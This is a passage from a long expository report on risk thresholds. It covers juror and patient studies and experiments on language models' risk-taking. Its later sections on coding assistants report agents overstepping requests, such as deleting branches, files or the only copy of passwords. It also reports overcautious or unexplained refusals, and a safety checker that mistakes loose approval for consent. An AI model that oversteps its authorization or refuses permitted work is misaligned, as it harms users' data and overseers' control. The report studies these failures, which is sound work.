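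Suppose a juror rates outcomes from 0 to 100. She gives 100 to either correct verdict, 20 to acquitting a guilty person, and 0 to convicting an innocent one. Convicting an innocent person is then 100 points worse than acquitting them, and acquitting a guilty person is 80 points worse than convicting them. She should therefore convict when the probability of guilt is above 100/(100 + 80), or about 56%.

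The same juror might well say 90% if a researcher asked her directly. For her ratings to imply that figure, she would have to give 89 points to letting a guilty person go free, nearly as many as she gives to convicting one. Few people would rate it so highly. A juror who puts both errors near the bottom of the scale ends up with an inferred threshold near 50%, whatever she believes about reasonable doubt.

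Connolly (1987), in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*, argues that the mismatch arises partly because people are unclear about which error is worse, and not only because of the methods. On this view, people can repeat that guilt requires near certainty without having thought about how many guilty people this would set free.

Large surveys suggest that the public's values don't match the legal standard. For *Error Aversions and Due Process*, Garrett and Mitchell (2023) surveyed more than 12,000 Americans, most of whom considered wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* puts that share at 63%. For someone who also considers the two correct verdicts equally good, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, which is roughly the civil standard. For someone who accepts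 Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, it gives 10/11, or about 91%.

These values also predict how people vote. In one experiment that Garrett and Mitchell describe, all participants saw the same evidence, and 58% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful convictions. Reminding people of Blackstone's maxim may not help much. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice reports that when a defence lawyer quoted it in a mock burglary trial, it did not sway participants already inclined to convict.

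But a survey answer of "equally bad" doesn't prove that someone would convict at 51%. In a Texas assault case that Garrett and Mitchell discuss, 49 of 61 prospective jurors disagreed with Blackstone's ratio. An appeals court pointed out that some might have thought ten was the wrong number, while others might have rejected any error as unacceptable. People who refuse to rank two errors may be refusing the trade-off, in which case the formula gives them a threshold they don't hold.

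It is also unclear which method measures the real threshold. Dhami (2008), in *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, compared direct answers, thresholds inferred from values, and membership functions. The three methods gave different thresholds that were uncorrelated across people, yet all three predicted verdicts equally well. Dhami suggests that they may capture different aspects of what people mean.

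An assistant could run into the same problem with the upgrade that saves 2 hours or loses 20. The hours imply a threshold of about 9%. If the user instead rates the benefit of success at 3 out of 10 and the harm of failure at 9 out of 10, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. The same user might also say, "Stop if the chance is above 5%." The hours are a better basis for the calculation than the ratings, because an hour gained is as long as an hour lost, while a point of benefit may not equal a point of harm. But the 5% limit is an instruction, and the assistant should follow it unless the user changes it.

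#### Thresholds that move with the evidence

In decision theory, how sure someone needs to be shouldn't depend on how sure they already are. Scurich tested this in *The dynamics of reasonable doubt* (2012), using three studies that tracked mock jurors as they heard each piece of evidence. The jurors' implicit threshold for conviction fell when a piece of evidence made guilt look more likely and rose when it made guilt look less likely. Larger shifts were associated with greater confidence in the verdict.

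Scurich explains this as a way of avoiding close calls. Jurors who are leaning towards conviction feel more comfortable if the evidence clears the threshold easily, so they lower the threshold without noticing. A user may do something similar after watching a library upgrade pass its first nine tests. They would have good reason to think failure less likely, but they might also start to accept a higher chance of failure, which the tests don't justify. An assistant should therefore ask for the user's threshold before showing its own estimate of the risk.

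### Why courts refuse a number

Although words produce so much disagreement, American and English courts firmly oppose giving jurors a numerical threshold for conviction, such as a 90% probability of guilt. When Simon asked judges whether jurors should estimate a probability and leave the court to apply a threshold, over 90% preferred the existing system. They said that percentages can't include all the tangible and intangible factors that go into a finding of guilt, and that jurors already understand the standard as judges intend it.

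Federal judges who commented on the 1981 questionnaire had similar objections. Some called percentages mechanical or too theoretical, and others said the standard takes its meaning from the case. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, also suggested that describing some things in precise mathematical terms may have significant drawbacks. One possible drawback is that a number makes the accepted error explicit. A judge who told jurors to convict at 90% would be telling a defendant that he could be imprisoned despite a one-in-ten chance that he was innocent.

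Scurich adds two less principled reasons. Trial judges avoid saying anything that could give a defendant grounds for appeal, and nobody can say with authority where a figure such as 90% should come from. Decision theory gives a threshold once a society has chosen a ratio of errors, but it provides no way to choose that ratio.

The claim that jurors already understand the standard is the weakest of these reasons. Jurors in Simon and Mahan's study gave nearly the same number for the criminal and civil standards, while judges' numbers for the two were 28 points apart. Scurich cites a Michigan study of 600 eligible jurors in which only about a third understood that proof beyond reasonable doubt doesn't require absolute certainty. The objection that guilt isn't a matter of percentages is harder to answer, but jurors can't avoid uncertainty by leaving out the numbers. US Supreme Court Justice John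 Harlan wrote in 1970 that jurors can only acquire a belief about what *probably* happened.

There is also some evidence that jurors apply a standard of proof more as intended when it is stated as a number. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) ran mock trials in which only the standard of proof and its description changed. As Scurich reports, participants who read ordinary legal wording were equally likely to find against the defendant under the strictest standard and the weakest. When the standards were stated as probabilities, the strictest one significantly reduced such verdicts. Kagehiro (1990), in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reviewed studies of this kind and found that numbers had the intended effect on verdicts, alone or combined with the legal definition, while legal definitions alone did not. Dhami and colleagues consider the wider evidence mixed.

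Lawyers bring numbers into court anyway, often in worse forms. Scurich quotes a prosecutor who placed the standard of proof somewhere between the 75 and 90 yard lines of a football field. Another prosecutor compared it to a 1,000-piece puzzle with 60 pieces missing, which would be 94%.

Judges can also misuse a survey. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (Seltzer, Canan and colleagues, 2016) describes an appeal in which the only evidence against the accused was an eyewitness identification made with a certainty of "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority found this legally insufficient, partly because of Simon and Mahan's results, and said that very few judges, if any, would consider 80% enough. But 31% of the judges surveyed had set their threshold at 80% or lower. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard a search for fool's gold.

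The judges' worry about factors that a percentage leaves out also applies to assistants. A 5% limit on the chance of a long repair does not cover data loss or harm to a colleague's work. This is a reason to attach the number to a named harm rather than go back to "some risk". A juror with an unusual idea of reasonable doubt also has to persuade the other jurors. Users usually lack this protection, because an assistant can act on its own reading of "some risk" without persuading anyone.

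### How much risk patients will accept

Medical researchers can measure a patient's *maximum acceptable risk* instead of interpreting a phrase. This is the highest chance of a particular harm that the patient would accept in return for a particular benefit.

One way to find a patient's maximum acceptable risk is to describe a treatment and keep raising its risk until the patient declines. Suppose a drug would reduce severe bowel symptoms to mild ones, but with a 0.1% chance each year of a fatal infection. If the patient would take it, the interviewer raises the risk to 0.2%, then 0.5%, then 1%. A patient who accepts 0.5% and declines 1% has a maximum between the two.

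Researchers can also infer the figure from choices. They show patients a series of treatment pairs, in which one treatment relieves more symptoms and the other is safer, and ask which they would take. A statistical model then estimates how much weight the patients give to each improvement and each increase in risk. Suppose reducing severe symptoms to mild ones is worth 2 points, and each percentage point of yearly risk takes away 4. The patients would then accept a yearly risk of at most 0.5%, the level at which the risk cancels out the benefit. If reducing moderate symptoms to mild ones is worth only 0.8 points, they would accept at most 0.2% for that improvement.

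Johnson and colleagues (2007) used the choice method in *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences*. Crohn's disease is a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and some of its treatments carry a small risk of fatal side effects. Patients chose between hypothetical treatments that differed in how well they controlled the disease and how likely they were to cause these side effects. They were willing to accept higher risks for greater relief, so a patient's maximum acceptable risk of a fatal side effect depends on how much relief the treatment offers.

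The same holds for upgrades, where the break-even threshold rises with the time an upgrade would save. If an assistant learns a 9% limit from one upgrade and applies it to every later one, it will refuse some upgrades that the user would have accepted.

Both methods can distort the answer. When an interviewer raises the risk step by step, the patient may take the starting figure as a hint about what is normal. Someone who starts at 0.1% may therefore end up with a lower limit than someone who starts at 5% and works down. A patient who accepts every risk on the list has no measured limit. In the choice method, patients may treat 0.2% and 0.5% as equally tiny and choose by the benefits alone. The model would then give too little weight to risk and overestimate the maximum acceptable risk.

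An assistant could use the stepwise method for the upgrade: "It would save you about 2 hours, but a failure would take 20 hours to fix. Would you go ahead if the chance of failure were 1 in 50? What about 1 in 20, or 1 in 10?" This is easier to answer than a request for a threshold, because each step describes something the user might face. If the user stops at 5% when the questions start low and at 15% when they start high, the assistant has better grounds to go ahead below 5%, hold back above 15%, and ask about upgrades in between than to treat the average, 10%, as the user's limit.

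## Experiments on whether language models act on a stated tolerance

Once a user settles on a threshold, the assistant still has to act on it. Researchers have tested whether language models become more careful when errors have worse consequences, whether they respond to words such as "cautious", and how much risk they take when nobody has stated a tolerance. The models tested date from 2023 to 2026, and the newer ones behave differently in some respects.

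### Telling a model what an error costs

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published RiskEval, a test in which ten models could answer a question or decline it. The questions came from sets of school arithmetic problems and graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection so hard that these models got most of it wrong. A right answer earned one point, and the prompt set the penalty for a wrong one at between 0.1 and 100 points.

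The models kept answering almost every question, even when a 100-point penalty for a wrong answer meant they should have answered only when 99% sure. At that penalty, a model that answers when it is 90% sure loses 9.1 points on average. The models' stated confidence hardly changed either, and explicitly telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

The researchers then replaced the models' own decisions about whether to answer with a simple external rule, which withheld an answer if the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, on a scale where getting everything wrong scores about −1. But no model scored above zero, the score for never answering.

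The rule could do no better because it relied on the models' own confidence, which was often far too high. GPT-5-nano had the lowest average confidence, at 51%, and scored closest to zero. Qwen3-Next had an average confidence of 94% but scored −0.37 even with the rule in place. An assistant that used a similar rule for upgrades would need failure estimates that had been checked against the results of earlier upgrades.

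RiskEval shows that stating the stakes in the prompt wasn't enough to make the ten models it tested act on them. A coding assistant that ignored the size of a loss in the same way would treat a 20-hour repair and a 2,000-hour loss alike. RiskEval doesn't show that assistants do this, because its penalties were only numbers in a quiz and its questions had checkable answers.

#### Why a model might ignore the stakes

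*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and general knowledge, and told them how many points right and wrong answers were worth. In one version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could lose a model points but never gain it any. On the science questions, the models declined to answer only 6% to 42% of the time in this version.

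The researchers then removed the question and left a bare gamble, such as choosing one of four boxes under the same scoring. The models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently identify a bad bet, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and estimate their confidence.

Splitting the task into steps helped when errors were heavily penalized. In this method, called prompt chaining, the model answers the question in one step, estimates its confidence in a second, and decides whether to submit the answer in a third. The table gives the six models' average scores on the science questions, where 1 is a perfect score and declining every question scores 0.

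| What the model received | Right answer +1, wrong answer −8 | Right answer +8, wrong answer −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| The question and the scoring | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Instructions to take the three steps in one reply | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Three separate prompts | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Separate prompts cut the losses in the first column by almost two-thirds, while telling the model to take the same steps within one reply made little difference. But separate prompts also lowered scores when the penalty for errors was low. GPT-4o mini then scored 0.14, slightly below the 0.16 expected from random guessing. So part of the improvement in the first column probably came from a general reluctance to answer rather than better judgement about when to answer.

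In one reply that Wu and colleagues reproduce, a model was 95% sure of its answer and faced an 8-point penalty for a wrong answer. Answering would have earned 0.55 points on average, but the model declined because the possible loss seemed too large. An assistant that reasons like this would turn down many upgrades that its user would accept.

These six models are now old, and newer ones calculate averages more reliably. But even the 2024 models could handle a gamble presented on its own, so a newer model's good results on such gambles don't prove that it will apply the same reasoning in the middle of a task.

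#### Recognizing a danger and acting anyway

Agents show a similar gap between what they know and what they do. For *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 cases in which an agent had done something dangerous with simulated tools. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing up space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered.

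The researchers tested nine models on these cases in three ways. When asked whether the action, described in general terms, was risky, the models answered yes more than 98% of the time. When given the full record of what the agent had done, they identified the danger in 78% of cases on average. When put in the agent's place just before the dangerous step, they acted safely in only 13%.

The researchers chose cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so that last figure doesn't mean that agents usually behave dangerously. The first two tests also contained no harmless actions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored perfectly. The drop is still informative because all three tests used the same cases.

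Warnings in the prompt made the agents safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 18% of cases without a warning and 55% with one. The figure rose to 80% when one step restated each proposed action in general terms and a separate copy of the model then reviewed it. As in the quiz experiments, the models did better when proposing an action and judging it were separate steps. But the reviewer checked for danger in general and wasn't told how much risk the user would accept, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would allow a risk that the user had knowingly approved.

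### Asking for caution or boldness in words

Users seldom give an assistant a table of penalties and are more likely to tell it to be careful, or not to worry too much. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested the effect of such language on six small open models, using a 13-question survey that financial planners give to clients. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and three gambles, the riskiest of which is a 5% chance of $100,000. Higher scores mean a greater willingness to take risks.

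Each model answered the survey under a neutral prompt, a prompt that encouraged boldness, and a prompt that encouraged caution, each in five wordings. The table shows two models' scores before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions.

| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
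| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

All six models shifted in the direction the prompt asked for, and those trained to follow instructions shifted most. A user who tells such a model to be careful will probably get more caution, but can't know how much. After instruction training, the two models in the table had similar scores with a neutral prompt, yet the bold prompt raised one by about 17 points and the other by 22. The scores don't correspond to any probability of failure, so we can't infer from them whether "be careful" would make an assistant stop at a 5% chance of failure or at 1%.

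Wang, Li and Chen also tried to give the models an exact risk attitude. They chose a formula for how a hypothetical person values money, used it to generate that person's choices between lotteries, and put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt as examples. Adding more examples did not improve the models' predictions of the person's other choices. Training the models further on such choices worked much better. With the more effective of two training methods, the models matched 85% to 98% of the choices in new lotteries.

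After that training, the models' answers to DOSPERT, a survey of risk-taking in different areas of life, changed more on questions about money than on questions about health, ethics and social life. People's attitudes to risk also vary between areas, but the models' variation came from the training data and not from anything a user had said. An assistant that learned its user's attitude to risk from investment choices might therefore apply little of it to software.

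These models were small even by 2025 standards, and larger ones may learn more from examples in a prompt. A developer could check by telling an assistant to "be careful", offering it a series of upgrades with known stakes and rising chances of failure, and recording the chance of failure at which it stopped accepting them. This would measure the threshold that the instruction produces in that assistant, at least for upgrades like those tested.

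#### Guessing a tolerance from a description

An assistant may also try to infer its user's tolerance from other information. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, gave eight models 1,720 investor profiles and asked for a risk tolerance score for each. The correct score came from a formula that adds or subtracts points for factors such as age, debts, income, experience and investment strategy. Scores run from −14 for the most conservative investor to 28 for the most aggressive.

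All eight models overestimated the risk tolerance of conservative investors, with average scores 7 to 13 points above the benchmark of −5. Their averages were 2 to 5 points too high for moderate investors and within about a point of the benchmark for aggressive ones. Such errors would serve cautious users worst, because the model would take risks for them that they didn't want.

The size of the error is uncertain, though. Chawla and colleagues compared each group with a single score near the middle of its range, so part of the gap could come from conservative profiles that fell near the top of the conservative range. The researchers also devised the formula themselves. It mixes an investor's willingness to take risks with their capacity to bear losses, and nobody checked it against what real investors would accept. The paper puts more emphasis on differences by country and gender, which should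 not have affected the score, but these differences were much smaller, usually less than a point.

Models can also rely on stereotypes. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had two small models judge 400 invented people, each described in about 125 words. One of them, Llama 3 8B, labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. Some studies of real people find that women are more cautious on average, but that doesn't justify labelling almost every woman risk-averse.

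The labels were also only weakly related to the choices the models made when playing the same people. When Llama was asked to divide $10 between shares and government bonds, it put $6.33 into shares when playing a man and $5.11 when playing a woman. In a series of more complicated gambles, its choices for men and women were almost identical. An assistant could therefore describe its user as cautious but still choose as it would for anyone else.

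Liu and colleagues trained the models to act more consistently with the labels, and report that this improved the match. But the labels came from the models' own first guesses, so the training taught them to act on a stereotype more reliably. The 400 people were fictional and couldn't say what risks they would accept, whereas an assistant could ask a real user.

#### How models read probability words

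When a user says "go ahead if it's unlikely to break", what a model does depends partly on how it interprets "unlikely". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, such as "unlikely" and "possible". The models ranked the expressions much as people do, but gave higher numbers for most of them, including "unlikely". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. A model that gives "unlikely" a higher number than its user does would accept more risk than the user meant. The paper also describes an earlier study in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they believed the statement it described. If that carries over to instructions, a model might allow more risk under "unlikely to break" when it expects an upgrade to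 fail, which is when the limit matters most. Models' descriptions of their own confidence can also mislead users. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found that models often use words like "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person using the same word would be.

### What models do when nobody states a tolerance

If the user gives no usable limit, the assistant's own habits determine how much risk it takes. Mikaelson and colleagues measured these habits in November 2026 with a method that economists use on people. The model chooses between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers vary the guaranteed amount, repeat each choice many times, and fit a curve to the answers to find the amount the model would accept half the time. A lower amount means more caution, because the model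 gives up more of the gamble's average payoff to avoid the risk.

The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the neutral switch point in these results is about 9.5. A model that goes by the average chooses the gamble over 9 certain tokens, and at 10 the two options are equal. In practice such models took the certain 10, so the fitted curve crossed the halfway mark between 9 and 10.

In some versions the model chose for itself, and in others it chose for a human or another AI, whose preferences it had to estimate. The tokens had no stated use. The table gives the switch points.

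| Model | For a human | For itself | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7.76 | 9.60 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.98 | 9.10 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.34 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.10 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.46 | 9.64 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.48 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.58 | 10.44 | 9.86 |

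Five of the nine models (Kimi K3, Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.8 Flash) were clearly more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. The other four made no reliable distinction. Most people are somewhat risk-averse in lottery experiments, so a model that chooses strictly by average payoff probably takes more risk than most of its users would take for themselves.

In the running example, a rough calculation on the same assumptions as the one for Holt and Laury's lotteries gives a decision threshold of about 7% for a model with a switch point near 8, like Opus 5 and Kimi K3, compared with 9% for a neutral model. These two models would refuse an upgrade with an 8% chance of failure and GPT-5.6 Sol would accept it, but neither decision would be based on what the user wanted.

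The calculation extrapolates beyond the evidence, because every gamble in the study had even odds. People treat small probabilities differently from moderate ones, and models may do so too. An assistant deciding about an upgrade usually faces a small chance of a large loss. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't test this case, but they name it as a subject for further work.

#### Larger stakes and changes of wording

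A model's default caution can grow with the stakes. In another experiment, the researchers offered models gambles over money, with average payoffs ranging from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average payoff to avoid the smallest gamble and about 24% to avoid the largest. By the same rough calculation, its threshold for the upgrade would fall from 7% to just under 5%. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral on the smallest gamble and gave up about 8% to avoid the largest. Some users would want this extra caution, but a company that tested an assistant only on small jobs wouldn't discover how it treats large ones.

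Sonnet 5 was also neutral in the game with tokens, so its caution depended on the form of the question as well as the amount. Opus 5 was the most sensitive to such details among the four models that the researchers checked closely. Its switch point moved by about 0.95 tokens when they changed which option came first, and by about 1.46 when they showed all the certain amounts together instead of one at a time. The second shift is larger than the gap between its choices for itself and for a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, neither change had any effect. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its own figures show the opposite.)

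#### How the situation changes the default

The researchers also described thirteen realistic decisions, such as which crop to plant in a drought or where to invest teachers' pensions. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious only about the pensions. In its written explanation for the pension decision, Opus 5 calculated that the riskier fund paid more on average, but objected that the teachers hadn't consented to the risk and couldn't easily recover from a loss. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reveal why a model chose as it did.

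Earlier models' choices depended more on the situation. In four of the seven model families compared across generations, the newer model treated almost every realistic decision as a plain gamble with the same numbers. Two other models examined the written explanations for choices that followed the average. The share of explanations that didn't discuss the situation at all rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The older models could usually calculate the average correctly, but the details of the case more often overrode it in their choices.

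This trend makes newer models more predictable, but it could be a problem for users who describe their circumstances and leave the assistant to draw the conclusion. For example, a user might mention that the program has to work for a demonstration tomorrow, expecting the assistant to be more careful. If the model's decision is based only on the hours gained and lost, it might not adjust unless the user also gives a number for the damage.

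Choices varied less with wording when the description stated what a bad result would lead to. In three decisions, the worse outcome was simply a lower quantity, such as less revenue, and small changes in wording moved the switch point by 0.15 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. In three others, the worse outcome triggered a definite event, such as the closure of a bridge, and small changes in wording moved the switch point by 0.01 to 0.06. For some of the first three decisions, most of the movement came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximize the quantity.

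Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a definite consequence gives the model one obvious policy, which is to avoid it. With a bare quantity, it's unclear whether to maximize or hold back, so the model decides anew each time. They call this explanation tentative, and three cases of each kind are too few to establish it. If it's right, an assistant would act more consistently on "a failure would take the site offline" than on "some risk is fine". But it might still act against the user's wishes, for example by consistently refusing even a tiny chance of taking the site offline.

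Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest example of a model assuming an attitude to risk when none was given. Its written reasoning about plain gambles included the observation that the decision maker's attitude to risk was unspecified. It then assumed either caution or neutrality, depending on the size of the gamble. A user who saw only the final choice wouldn't know that the model had made an assumption, or that it would make a different one for a larger gamble.

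#### Refusing to choose

Claude Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the requests to choose tokens for a human and all of the requests to choose for itself. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had refused none of the same prompts. In a decision about how much independence an AI system should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option did, which suggests that it was the wording that led to refusals, rather than extreme caution. A safety filter produced the refusals without giving a reason, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered them. A designer can't use such refusals to tell at what level of risk the model would stop.

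#### When the model has to judge the danger itself

The gambles came with exact odds, which an assistant seldom has. In the drone, triage and investment tasks that Sun and colleagues published in July 2026, the models had to rate the danger themselves from incomplete information, which is closer to ordinary work.

Most of the models were consistent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the danger similarly, it made the same kind of decision almost every time. Grok 4 did so in about 80% of cases overall, but only 66% when triaging patients. Qwen3-Max's decisions followed its ratings closely, but in the drone task its ratings of identical conditions varied widely. A clearer statement of the user's tolerance might make Grok 4 more consistent, but it wouldn't correct Qwen3-Max's ratings of the danger.

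Models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest across tasks, but this finding covers only five models because the researchers left out Grok 4, which didn't fit the pattern. The drone task is also weaker evidence than the other two, since the danger ratings used in the analysis came from a review after each flight and the outcome could have influenced them. As the danger rose, a model's decisions changed more sharply in some tasks than in others. A developer could therefore use one task to guess which of two models would be bolder in another, but not to predict the level of danger at which either would stop.

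The people who did the same tasks ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models fell in a narrow band near the middle. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on feedback from many people pulls models towards an average attitude to risk, although their experiments didn't test this. None of the six models would have been a good match for a user at either end of the human range, so that user would have had to tell the assistant how much risk they would accept.

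## How deployed assistants read approval

Users seldom tell a coding assistant what probability of failure they would accept. Instead, they give approval by clicking a button to let it run a command, accepting a plan, or typing a request such as "clean up my branches" without details. The assistant, or a program that supervises it, then has to decide which actions the approval covers. Company records, an independent benchmark and a widely reported accident provide evidence of how this works in practice.

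### What a vague request authorizes

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a second AI model, the checker, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Reading files and editing code inside the project skip this check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. The checker handles most other actions, including commands that could delete or publish something.

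The checker works from the user's messages and the assistant's commands. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations because they might wrongly persuade the checker that the user had implicitly approved an action. Anthropic also tried a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic's rule for interpreting the user's messages is that a request authorizes only what it asks for. Anything the assistant chooses to do on its own is unauthorized until the user agrees. The question "Can we fix this?" does not authorize a fix, and "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of branches (parallel versions of a program's code).

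That example is adapted from Anthropic's internal log of incidents. A user asked Claude to clean up old branches, and Claude selected branches on a remote server by matching their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, a user said "cancel my job" and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

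Under this rule, the checker considers what an action would do and whether the user's words cover it, but doesn't compare the probability of failure with a decision threshold. In the running example, a user who says "upgrade the library, some risk is fine" has asked for the upgrade, so the rule would probably allow it whether the chance of a 20-hour repair was 8% or 30%. But it would not let the assistant delete a colleague's files to make the upgrade work.

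### When a loose approval passes for consent

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. The checker's first stage is a fast filter that blocks when in doubt. On its own, the filter missed 6.6% of the overreach and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. With both stages, the checker blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overreach.

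That is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had correctly identified the danger but took something the user had said as permission. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the checker took this to cover a forced update that overwrites the code's history. It could also treat the user's approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

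A checker that detected danger better would therefore not have prevented most of these mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that agents act more safely when a separate model reviews their proposals, but their reviewer looked only for danger. A reviewer that also has to judge consent can misjudge that too. A remark like "some risk is fine" is easy to misjudge because it sounds like permission but doesn't name any action or harm.

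Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed cases tend to look more like what the user asked for, the checker probably misses a larger share of them. Anthropic's employees may also phrase requests differently from other users.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

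### What a click on "approve" shows

Few users seem to review every action carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans for a whole task.

Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That figure alone isn't strong evidence, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 2% of requests deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 98%. The rejected plans suggest that users read plans more closely, but people also reject plans because they dislike the design or have changed their minds about the task.

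An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence about attention. In it, 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, used Claude Code in a test environment. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, but the decline is what we would expect if repeated requests wear down attention.

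The checker blocked 89% of the same planted commands. These were obviously dangerous and presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, so the checker had no loose approval to misread. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean it had improved on the 83% it caught in the real cases of overreach.

The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own programs. Someone with an irreplaceable database might read more carefully. Anthropic therefore looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

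This comparison also has selection problems. It includes only flagged sessions from users who had let Anthropic use their data. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The difference between 6.3% and 2.4% could be due to the users or their tasks as much as to the checker.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published these figures when announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it sells models that it wants customers to leave running for hours. It did publish the unflattering 17% miss rate, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the announcement doesn't include the data outsiders would need to check the comparisons.

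Even if the figures are accurate, they don't measure how much risk users will tolerate. A permission request shows a command, but not the chance that it will fail or how long a failure would take to repair. A user who reads the command and thinks it is safe clicks the same button as one who accepts a risk or one who hasn't read it. An assistant that takes a long run of approvals as evidence that its user is willing to take risks may be wrong, because the user may only be tired of being asked.

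This makes the checker's reliance on earlier approvals more worrying. If the user approved the earlier action without reading it, that approval is poor evidence that they accept even that action's risk, let alone a similar one. The same caution applies to standing permissions, which users set up to avoid further requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking.

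### Stating the scope of a request

*Overeager Coding Agents*, a benchmark published by outside researchers in May 2026, tests what happens when a request doesn't state its limits. It is the benchmark in which Claude Code deleted the only copy of a system's passwords during a casual clean-up. Each of its 500 scenarios gives the agent a harmless task in a folder of files where it could easily do more than the user asked, such as delete a backup.

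Before using each scenario, the researchers checked that the task could be finished without overstepping and that a scripted cautious agent overstepped less than a scripted reckless one. They then ran four coding assistants with six underlying models, for about 7,500 runs in all. They used fixed rules, rather than another AI model, to determine from the logs and changed files whether an agent had overstepped.

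In a separate set of 76 scenarios, the researchers wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one included a block of text stating the scope of the user's consent. The table shows how often Claude Code overstepped with three models.

| Model used in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

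The paper's summary reports the rise from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code, but that result comes from running Claude Code with GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rise was from 3.9% to 15.8%.

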